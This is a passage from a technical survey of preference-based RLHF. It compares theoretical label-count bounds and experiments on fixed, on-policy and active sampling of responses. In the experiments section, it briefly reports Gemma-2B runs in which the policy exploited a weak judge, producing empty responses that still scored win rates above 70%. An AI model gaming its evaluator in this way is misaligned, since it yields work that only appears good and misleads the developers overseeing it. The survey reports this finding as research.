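Developers often generate a pool of responses, then let the learner choose from it. If π_ref gives a response with probability 0.0001, a pool of sixteen responses per prompt, the size that Asghari and colleagues use, contains it 0.16% of the time, regardless of the selection rule.

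Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, state the condition on the pool exactly. Their learner has a log of an agent's past steps without rewards, and it can ask for the numerical reward of a limited number of them. It doesn't query comparisons. For an idealised selection rule, they prove that

gap ≤ G + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √(2Kr/B).

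B is the number of labels, r is the number of feature directions the rule covers, α is the width of the confidence interval, and γ is the discount on future rewards. G is the error that comes from not knowing how the environment works. It depends only on the log, so labels cannot reduce it. K is the pool's coverage coefficient, the smallest number for which

Σ(π*) ≤ K · Σ(ν), where Σ is the average of φφᵀ and ν is a distribution over the pool.

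Active selection makes it unimportant how common an item is in the pool, but the pool must still contain it. If π* uses a feature direction that no item in the pool contains, K is infinite for every ν. If some items do contain it, ν can give them extra weight. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 items contain the deciding feature. A learner that picks 1,000 items uniformly gets an average of 0.1 items with that feature, while an active learner can find all ten from their features before it asks for any labels. It may then need several labels on each to average out the noise.

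Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule called SURE, which multiplies an item's uncertainty by an estimate of how likely it is to lead to high rewards. In a large simulated maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of the states to reach 95% of the return from full labelling. Uniform selection needed 2.88%, and selection by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%. Uncertainty alone helped little because most of the uncertain states had nothing to do with reaching the goal. These percentages measure how much of a given pool each rule must label, so we can't tell from them whether a better pool would have given a better policy.

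For comparisons, Pace and colleagues analysed a learner that picks pairs from a stored set of trajectories, either uniformly or by uncertainty. The part of the gap that comes from reward error is at most of order

a · κ · C_R · √(log(N)/n),

where C_R is a concentrability coefficient for the reward, N measures the size of the reward class and n is the number of labels. Uniform sampling has a = 1. Uncertainty sampling has some value of a between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is below 1. The coefficient C_R remains with both rules.

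This dependence disappears if the learner creates new trajectories. Pace and colleagues fit a model of the environment to the stored data, find the policies that are optimal under some plausible reward, and simulate the two whose outcomes are hardest to rank. They counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. In a small artificial problem, uniform sampling from the pool needed 32, uncertainty sampling needed 30, and simulation needed 4. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, uncertainty sampling needed 642 and simulated trajectories needed 225.

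In the artificial problem, querying simulated trajectories helped far more than choosing carefully among those in the pool. The simulated trajectories still depend on the stored data, because the learned environment model is reliable only where the data cover the target policy. For text, the equivalent of simulation is generating new responses, and rare ones again take many samples to find.

### When one response nearly always wins

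Even with the right response in hand, a label on it may contain little information. The curvature factor κ measures this loss, and it grows exponentially with the reward range R:

κ = 1/σ′(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

An error in an estimated win probability becomes a reward error about κ times as large. For example, an estimate accurate to within 0.001 gives the reward difference to within 0.004 if the two responses are evenly matched, but only to within about 0.15 if the difference is 5. If the difference is 10, the labels barely constrain it.

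The number of labels the learner needs therefore depends heavily on the choice of opponent. Suppose it wants to know whether a new response's reward is 1 higher than that of its current best response or only equal to it. If it compares the new response with the current best, the predicted win rates are 73% and 50%, and about 18 labels separate them by two standard errors. If it instead uses an opponent whose reward is 5 lower than the current best's, the predicted win rates are 99.75% and 99.33%, and the same separation takes about 1,000 labels.

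Reward differences are large whenever one answer is plainly right. A response that wins 99.99% of its comparisons has a reward advantage of 9.2. The label count grows with κ² for Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method and both of Pace and colleagues' methods, and with e^(4R_max) for XPO.

Such a factor could be a weakness of the proofs, but Li and Yan showed that part of it is real. Besides their lower bound for VPO, they proved one for optimistic learners that, like XPO, draw one response in every pair from π_ref. In their example, three responses have rewards 0, R − 2 and R. The reference policy gives each of the two good responses with probability 1/m and the bad one otherwise, so it is a weak opponent for both. For β up to 1 and m up to e^(R/β), with probability at least 1/64, the gap stays at 0.01 or more for

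min(m, e^R/2)

rounds. With R = 10 and m = 100,000, that is about 11,000 rounds. A gap of 0.01 is small and the failure may be uncommon, so the theorem shows that such learners can be slow without showing that they usually are. The formula also contains m, so a reference policy that often gives good responses removes the obstacle.

### Opponents that improve

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, introduced SE-POPO, the first online RLHF algorithm whose label count grows only polynomially with the reward range, R_max. SE-POPO runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent policy. The opponent is π_ref in the first stage and the policy returned by the previous stage after that. SE-POPO's loss has a bonus for a high predicted win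 rate against the opponent, whereas XPO's has a bonus for high reward.

Labels measure win rates directly, so the bound on lost win rate has no exponential factor. However, a small loss of win rate can still correspond to a large loss of reward. Suppose the best response has a reward 10 higher than the opponent's, and the learner has found one with a reward 5 higher. Their win rates are 99.995% and 99.3%, so the learner has almost no reason to look further. In the next stage, the response it found becomes the opponent. The best response now wins 99.3% of the time, while the learner's response wins 50% of the time, and this difference is easy to detect.

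Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, the reward it gives up is at most 20R_max times the win rate it gives up. While the opponent is still poor, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough. The total number of labels is of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N)/ε².

The table compares the factors for several reward ranges.

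| R_max | Win rate at this difference | κ | e^(4R_max) | R_max⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 163,000 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

SE-POPO's bound is much smaller than XPO's, but not always smaller than others. The label count of Das and colleagues' APO grows with S³κ, where S limits the length of the reward weights. If S equals R_max, this factor is about 19,000 at a reward range of 5, compared with 78,000 for SE-POPO. SE-POPO's polynomial factor becomes the smaller of the two only from a range of about 9.

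SE-POPO's main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the pair. The Bradley-Terry model generally violates this when rewards are linear, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to a broader class of preference functions. Finally, the theorem assumes a very small β and a bounded KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref. Coverage therefore enters only through a logarithm. If π_ref never gives the best response, however, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

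An experiment with Llama 3 8B supports the argument about opponents. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of iterative DPO, one that drew both responses from the current policy and one that drew the second response from the starting model. By the end of the second round, the win rate against the weak starting model barely reflected improvement. Both versions won about 87% of comparisons against it, but the average reward model score was −3.35 for the first version and −4.09 for the second.

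Li and Yan's method, which updates the opponent every round, also avoids the exponential factor. For a list of A responses and no KL penalty, its regret is of order

(A^(3/2) · R_max^(3/2) + A² · R_max) · √T,

apart from logarithms. With a penalty, the bound also involves how much more often π_ref gives a worse response than a better one, but this ratio has the exponent β/(β + 1). At β = 0.1, a ratio of a million contributes a factor of at most about 3.5.

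### Few dimensions and overlapping policies

Bounds for active querying still depend on the structure of the problem, including the feature dimension d. APO's label count grows as d²/ε², which is 1.7 billion with 4,096 features and a target error of 0.1. The corresponding count for fixed sampling is of order C · d/ε², so active querying has the smaller bound only if C exceeds d. The dimension is small if a few known qualities of a response determine its reward.

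Developers can reduce d by compressing the features, as DEPO does. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 512 divides d² by 64, but the compression may discard something annotators care about.

Coverability is small for multiple-choice questions and for policies that mostly agree. Long free-form answers from a flexible policy class satisfy neither condition.

### When the model of rewards is wrong

Suppose the true reward differs from the best linear approximation by up to ζ. Take numerical labels on items with features z, let M be the average of zzᵀ over the labelled items, and fit the weights by least squares. Even with unlimited labels, the error in the linear part of the prediction for an item with features v can be as large as

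ζ · E|vᵀM⁻¹z| ≤ ζ · √(vᵀM⁻¹v).

If the labelled items follow the G-optimal design, vᵀM⁻¹v is at most d, so the error is at most ζ√d. If they come from π_ref, vᵀM⁻¹v can be large when the data cover v poorly. The same quantity therefore multiplies both the noise and the model's error, but more labels reduce only the noise. With d = 4,096 and ζ = 0.05, the bound ζ√d is 3.2, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

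Active querying can also hide the misspecification. Suppose a response's length ℓ ranges from 0 to 1, its true reward is 4ℓ(1 − ℓ), and the learner's only feature is length. The best responses have medium length and a reward of 1. The most uncertain pair is always the shortest and the longest response, since their features differ most. Both have reward 0, so each wins half the time, and the learner concludes that length doesn't matter. Its uncertainty about every pair shrinks towards zero, although its estimate of a reward difference may be off by 1. The active dataset contains no medium-length responses, so it shows no sign of the problem. Random pairs would not improve the linear fit much in this symmetric example, but they would show medium-length responses winning more often, so a developer could notice the problem and add a feature.

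A wrong preference model causes a similar problem. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. A learner with 100 labels on A against B and 100 on B against C fits a Bradley-Terry reward and predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. With one feature per response, its uncertainty about A against C is only about 0.14, because the model treats that difference as the sum of two well-measured ones. A learner that asks for a label only when uncertainty exceeds 0.2 would never ask about A against C, so it would never discover the cycle. Methods for general preferences avoid this error, but they have to learn more about individual pairs.

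XPO depends on its policy class in a similar way. Its proof uses π* as a candidate that fits all the labels apart from noise. If the class does not contain π*, the most optimistic policy that fits the labels need not be good.

### The regimes side by side

The table leaves out logarithms in the target error and most constants. Label counts grow as 1/ε², except SpannerSampling's, which grows as 1/ε when ε is below β. The bounds measure the gap in different ways, so they are best compared by the quantities they contain.

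| Regime | What the learner samples | What multiplies the label count | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data with pessimism (Zhan and colleagues) | Pairs from π_ref, collected once | C · κ² · log N | π_ref covers π*; the reward class contains the true reward |
| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | Both responses from the current policy | R², plus about C labels to get started | Linear softmax policies; features vary in every direction under π*; β about 1/R |
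| Uncertainty sampling from a pool (Pace and colleagues) | Stored pairs | C_R² · κ² · log N | The pool covers π* |
| APO (Das and colleagues) | The most uncertain pair of all | S³ · κ · d² | Linear rewards with known features; the learner can show any response |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | One response from the current policy, one from π_ref | C_cov · e^(4R_max) · log of the class size | The policy class contains π*; exact minimisation |
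| SpannerSampling (Foster and colleagues) | Many draws from π_ref, of which it labels few | d² · R_max²/β; C multiplies the draws instead | Linear softmax policies; numerical rewards; a known limit on C |
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | One response from the current policy, one from an opponent that improves in stages | d · R_max⁷ · log N | Linear win probabilities; very small β; bounded KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref |
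| Previous-policy opponent (Li and Yan) | One response from the current policy, one from the previous policy | A⁴ · R_max² + A³ · R_max³, with no KL penalty | A finite list of A responses; Bradley-Terry preferences |

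## Experiments comparing fixed, on-policy and active sampling

Unlike a learner with fixed data, an active learner usually collects preference labels on responses from its current policy and chooses which of those responses annotators compare. If it does better, either difference could be the reason. Experiments therefore have to measure the gain from on-policy data separately from any further gain from choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random.

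### Fixed data against on-policy data

Kim and colleagues compared fixed and on-policy DPO on TL;DR summarisation. They started from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a larger Pythia reward model to label the pairs. The on-policy learner wrote two new summaries for every prompt in each of five rounds. The fixed learner made five passes over the first round's pairs, which came from π_ref. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy learner finished well ahead in reward and in win rate as judged by GPT-5 mini. The fixed learner soon stopped improving and got worse after its first pass.

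Both learners made the same number of passes, but the on-policy learner received five times as many labels. The experiment shows that new labels on current responses help more than repeated training on old ones. It does not test the theory's stronger prediction that new labels on current responses also help more than the same number of new labels on responses from π_ref.

Kim and colleagues then used three methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied chat prompts. DPO learns from single labels, preference distillation from a reward model's predicted win probabilities, and REBEL from the difference between two reward scores. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model scored 32.0%.

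| Method | Fixed data | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, three passes or iterations | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation, three | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL, five | 33.9% | 42.9% |

On-policy data helped all three methods, including the two that avoid the noise of single labels. The advantage took more than one batch to appear. On-policy DPO scored 39.8% after one iteration, which was below fixed DPO's score after three passes, and 43.2% after two. This fits the theory, since the first batch comes from π_ref in both cases. The two versions of DPO performed about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Both scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and fixed DPO scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA.

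REBEL measures its penalty from the previous round's policy, and Kim and colleagues had predicted that this would eventually hurt its performance. Its score peaked at 43.8% after three iterations and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that corrects for the accumulated drift kept improving and reached 44.1%. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread across runs.

### A tenfold saving in labels

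Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much larger gain. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one label per prompt. A simulator provided the labels, using a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores two responses and uses the scores to sample a label under the Bradley-Terry model. To evaluate the trained model, the simulator compared it with the starting model on 1,000 other prompts.

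They tested four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of labelled responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | Fit a reward model to all the labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | Retrain both models from their starting points each time |
| Online | The current policy | Random, from 16 responses | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |
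| Information-directed | The current policy | The pair out of 16 responses on which the ensemble disagrees most | As for online, plus training of the ensemble |

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels reflects every difference between the first and last rows. Asghari and colleagues write that online learning and uncertainty-guided choice each bring enormous gains. They plot a separate curve for each algorithm but give a multiple only for the combined changes.

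The online algorithm differs from the offline one in more than the source of its responses. It updates both models continually, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, while the offline algorithm trains on random pairs. The online algorithm also uses what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to each response's training signal. Without the nudge, the signal is the response's predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half, and each update changes the response's log-probability in proportion to it. A response with a 60% chance gets a signal of 0.1, and its rival gets −0.1. A nudge of 0.02 would make these 0.12 and −0.08.

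Without the nudge, the online algorithm's win rate eventually collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of the collapse but gave lower win rates than the nudge did. Online algorithms without a separate reward model did only somewhat better than offline training. The gain from online training therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a team that switched an ordinary DPO pipeline to on-policy data might gain much less.

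Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of pair selection better, because the two update in nearly the same way. Apart from the choice of pair, the main difference is that the information-directed reward model ends in a small neural network and an ensemble instead of a single linear layer. Asghari and colleagues found that replacing the linear layer with a small network did not help the other algorithms. The further improvement is therefore good evidence that choosing pairs by disagreement helps, at least in this setup.

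Their examples show one way that choosing which pairs to label can help. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair provides almost no information because both responses give the same answer. If 12 of the 16 responses to a prompt give the same answer in different words, 66 of the 120 possible pairs compare two equivalent answers, so labeling pairs at random would waste more than half the labels on average.

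### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match, with one million labels, what offline training achieves with one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts they had, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

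The projected saving is very sensitive to the exponents. For it to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active algorithm as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also has both win rates approaching 100% as labels increase. If offline training levelled off below the active algorithm's win rate, no number of labels would be enough to match it, and the saving would be undefined.

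### Random pairs against a selection rule

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept every response on-policy and changed only how the learner selected what to label. They ran online DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The labels came from judges ranging from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5.

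The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those whose responses have the lowest average log-probability under the policy. Among these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that the DPO policy implies. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each run with three random seeds.

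The next table gives some of the results. The win rates are against the model before online DPO, and the capability change is the percentage-point change in average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability change, random | Capability change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
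| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

One cycle of selecting, labelling and updating on an H200 graphics processor took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues attribute the extra time to generating and scoring the candidate pool.

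They saw the clearest benefit of active selection in the Gemma-2B harmlessness runs, where it prevented large losses of capability. With random selection and the Beaver judge, the runs lost 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds. One run that lost nearly 30 points and two that barely changed would produce roughly these figures. Active selection may therefore have prevented a single collapse, and three seeds are too few to show how often it would do so. It did not prevent collapse everywhere, since the active runs in the last row of the table lost 9.4 points on average while the random runs gained slightly.

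Win rates alone can hide such a failure. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the trained model's win rate was above 70%.

### Bonuses that change what the policy generates

The exploration bonuses in XPO and DEPO can change which responses the policy produces next, which a selection rule cannot do. In a 2024 proof-of-concept test, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched several versions of DPO with significantly fewer preference labels.

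Zhang and colleagues compared online DPO, XPO and DEPO over three iterations, all starting from the same Llama 3 8B model. They also included POPO, a method from Chen and colleagues with a bonus for a high predicted win rate. In the table below, the first two columns of scores come from the same model that supplied the training labels. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench use other judges.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
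|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 | 8.29 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.38 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 | 8.45 |

XPO's lead over DPO on held-out prompts is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.6 points. DEPO's lead is 1.6 points, roughly a quarter of what online DPO gained between its second and third iterations (5.9 points). On AlpacaEval 2.0, online DPO raised the starting model's score from 10.2 to 36.1, and DEPO's bonus added another 5.4, so most of the improvement came without a bonus. The experiment has no fixed-data baseline, so it cannot show how much of that improvement required on-policy responses.

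The benefit also depends on the bonus weight. At one tenth of the default weight, DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 72.2%, and at twice the default it was 72.4%, both about the same as online DPO's. The default is the value in DEPO's theorem, which is some evidence that Zhang and colleagues did not choose it because it gave the best result.

They also varied the source of the two responses in each pair. DEPO's average reward after three iterations was 0.21 when both came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from π_ref. The win rates against a weak baseline were nearly the same, at 92.5% and 91.7%. This supports Li and Yan's argument that π_ref can be too weak to compare against. By default, all the methods in this study drew both responses from the current policy, but XPO's guarantee requires one from π_ref. The XPO results in the table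 are therefore not for the version its theory describes.

In a coding experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote two programs for each problem, and the one that passed more tests was labeled as preferred, without using a judge. On held-out problems of medium difficulty, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with online DPO, 15.2% with XPO and 18.8% with DEPO. On hard problems, the three methods differed by only one point, solving 8.7%, 9.4% and 9.7% respectively.

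### Choosing from stored comparisons

Das and colleagues tested Active Preference Optimization on fixed pools of response pairs. Both the active and random learners selected pairs from these pools instead of generating new responses with their current policies, so the experiments measure the value of active selection without on-policy sampling.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. The pool contained 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the 5% that the active rule chose predicted preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. Das and colleagues then trained one policy using the active learner's reward model, trained on 10% of the pool, and another using the random learner's best reward model, trained on 40%. The policy from the active learner won 60% of the comparisons between the two.

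The second experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Das and colleagues built the training pool to put random selection at a disadvantage. They scored the responses in the original pairs with a reward model and sorted the pairs by the difference between the two scores.

| Reward difference | Share of original pairs | Share of training pool |
|---|---|---|
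| Between −1 and 1 | 43% | 56% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 38% | 31% |
| Above 3 | 19% | 13% |

The pool contains more pairs of similar-quality responses than the original data, which Das and colleagues say makes random sampling more likely to hurt performance. When each method had 2,000 labels, the active learner's policy again won 60% of comparisons. The test had 2,000 prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain a 60:40 split, though variation between training runs might. The result shows that selection can help when a pool contains many uninformative pairs. Because Das and colleagues chose the mixture, the result is weaker evidence of how much selection would help on an ordinary dataset.

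Roy and colleagues studied how to choose among trained language models, not how to train one. They replayed stored comparisons one at a time and measured how often the learned routing rule ranked two models in the same order as the recorded judgement. On MT-Bench, with six models and eight question categories, their adaptive rule approached 80% agreement after 100 rounds, while uniform sampling did barely better than chance. The six models form 15 pairs, giving 120 combinations of pair and category, so 100 rounds provide less than one label per combination on average. The adaptive rule also did much better than uniform sampling on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on anonymous answers.

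The adaptive rule gave no advantage on newer data from the same project. Roy and colleagues took the five models with the most comparisons, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and ran both rules for 300 rounds. Neither did much better than chance. When all the models are evenly matched, every pair has the same estimated label variance, so the adaptive rule becomes uniform sampling.

In simulations with 1,000 rounds, the adaptive rule usually had a smaller gap than uniform sampling when both used the same estimator. Three other active rules from the literature sometimes did worse than uniform sampling, so a poor active rule can waste labels.

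### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random on-policy pairs. The two results would be compatible if most of the saving came from going online. But Asghari and colleagues also saw a large improvement over their own online algorithm with random pairs, so the results still conflict on how much active selection improves on random on-policy pairs.

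The selection rules are a more likely explanation. Oh and colleagues' rule favours pairs for which the policy implies a large reward difference, so the policy already predicts the winner with confidence. Asghari and colleagues' rule favours pairs on which the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Suppose each model in the ensemble predicts the chance that the first response wins, and a single model would predict the average of those chances.

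| Ensemble predictions | Reward margin of the average | Label variance m(1 − m) | Disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All 95% | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Half 5%, half 95% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A label is most useful in the third row, since it shows which half of the ensemble is wrong. The margin rule picks the second row. Roy and colleagues' rule, which uses the label variance, does not distinguish the first row from the third. Oh and colleagues' first stage favours prompts that allow many wordings, because entropy is high for these prompts whether or not the wordings differ in quality. It also favours prompts with long answers, because the entropy formula does not divide by length. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method, and their negative result may not extend to ensemble disagreement.

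The learners also differed. Oh and colleagues used DPO alone, while Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model and found that their online algorithms without one were not competitive. A well-chosen label might improve a reward model more than it improves a policy trained directly on the labeled pair, because the reward model then scores many new responses.

Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that random pairs are informative enough because a modern pretrained model already produces varied and relevant responses. Model strength cannot account for the whole disagreement, though, because Asghari and colleagues' Gemma model is larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested. The variety of the responses probably matters more, since random choice wastes more labels when most responses repeat each other.

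Finally, the evaluations mostly measure how highly a simulated judge scores a policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues each used a single judge both to supply the labels and to decide the win rates. A learner that finds high-scoring responses faster may also find the judge's mistakes faster, as the empty Gemma-2B responses show. Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger judge, and their sample responses are coherent, but they did not report a separate check of capabilities. Their simulated labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human labels do not.

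### Coverage in the experiments

None of these studies measured a concentrability coefficient, so none tests the theory directly. Zhang and colleagues came closest by measuring how widely the labelled pairs spread in feature space. They used the effective dimension (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the pairs' feature covariance. It equals the number of features when the variance is equal in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies in one direction. Divided by the number of features, the effective dimension they report is 0.73 for online DPO, 0.75 for XPO, 0.77 for POPO and 0.81 for DEPO.

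The top ten directions reportedly hold 69% of the variance for DPO and 59% for DEPO. This measure and the effective dimension both favour DEPO, but the reported figures are inconsistent. If ten directions hold 69% of the variance, the effective dimension is at most 10/0.69², or about 21, which is about 4% of DEPO's 512 features. At least one set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition. Even a correct figure would not be a concentrability coefficient, because pairs can spread widely in directions that don't matter for the best response.

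In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, a coefficient based on probability ratios would be hard to interpret. They generated responses for labelling by choosing each token from the model's five most likely tokens. The coefficient for their offline dataset is therefore infinite if the best policy ever uses a token outside the starting model's top five. Yet offline training kept improving as labels accumulated. The reward model may have generalised to responses it had not seen.

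The bounds for on-policy DPO predict that the saving over fixed sampling increases as the target accuracy rises, then levels off at about C/R². Asghari and colleagues' fitted curves instead imply a saving that grows without limit. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the bounds concern the suboptimality gap and the curves measure win rate against the starting model. The curves might also bend beyond the range of the data.

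A direct test would vary only the coverage of π_ref. For example, developers could prepare reference policies that give a known good response 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time, and count the labels each sampling method needs to reach the same reward. If the worst-case bounds describe typical behaviour, each tenfold drop in that frequency should multiply the labels needed for fixed sampling by about ten, while the number needed for active querying should barely change, provided the learner can generate the rare response.
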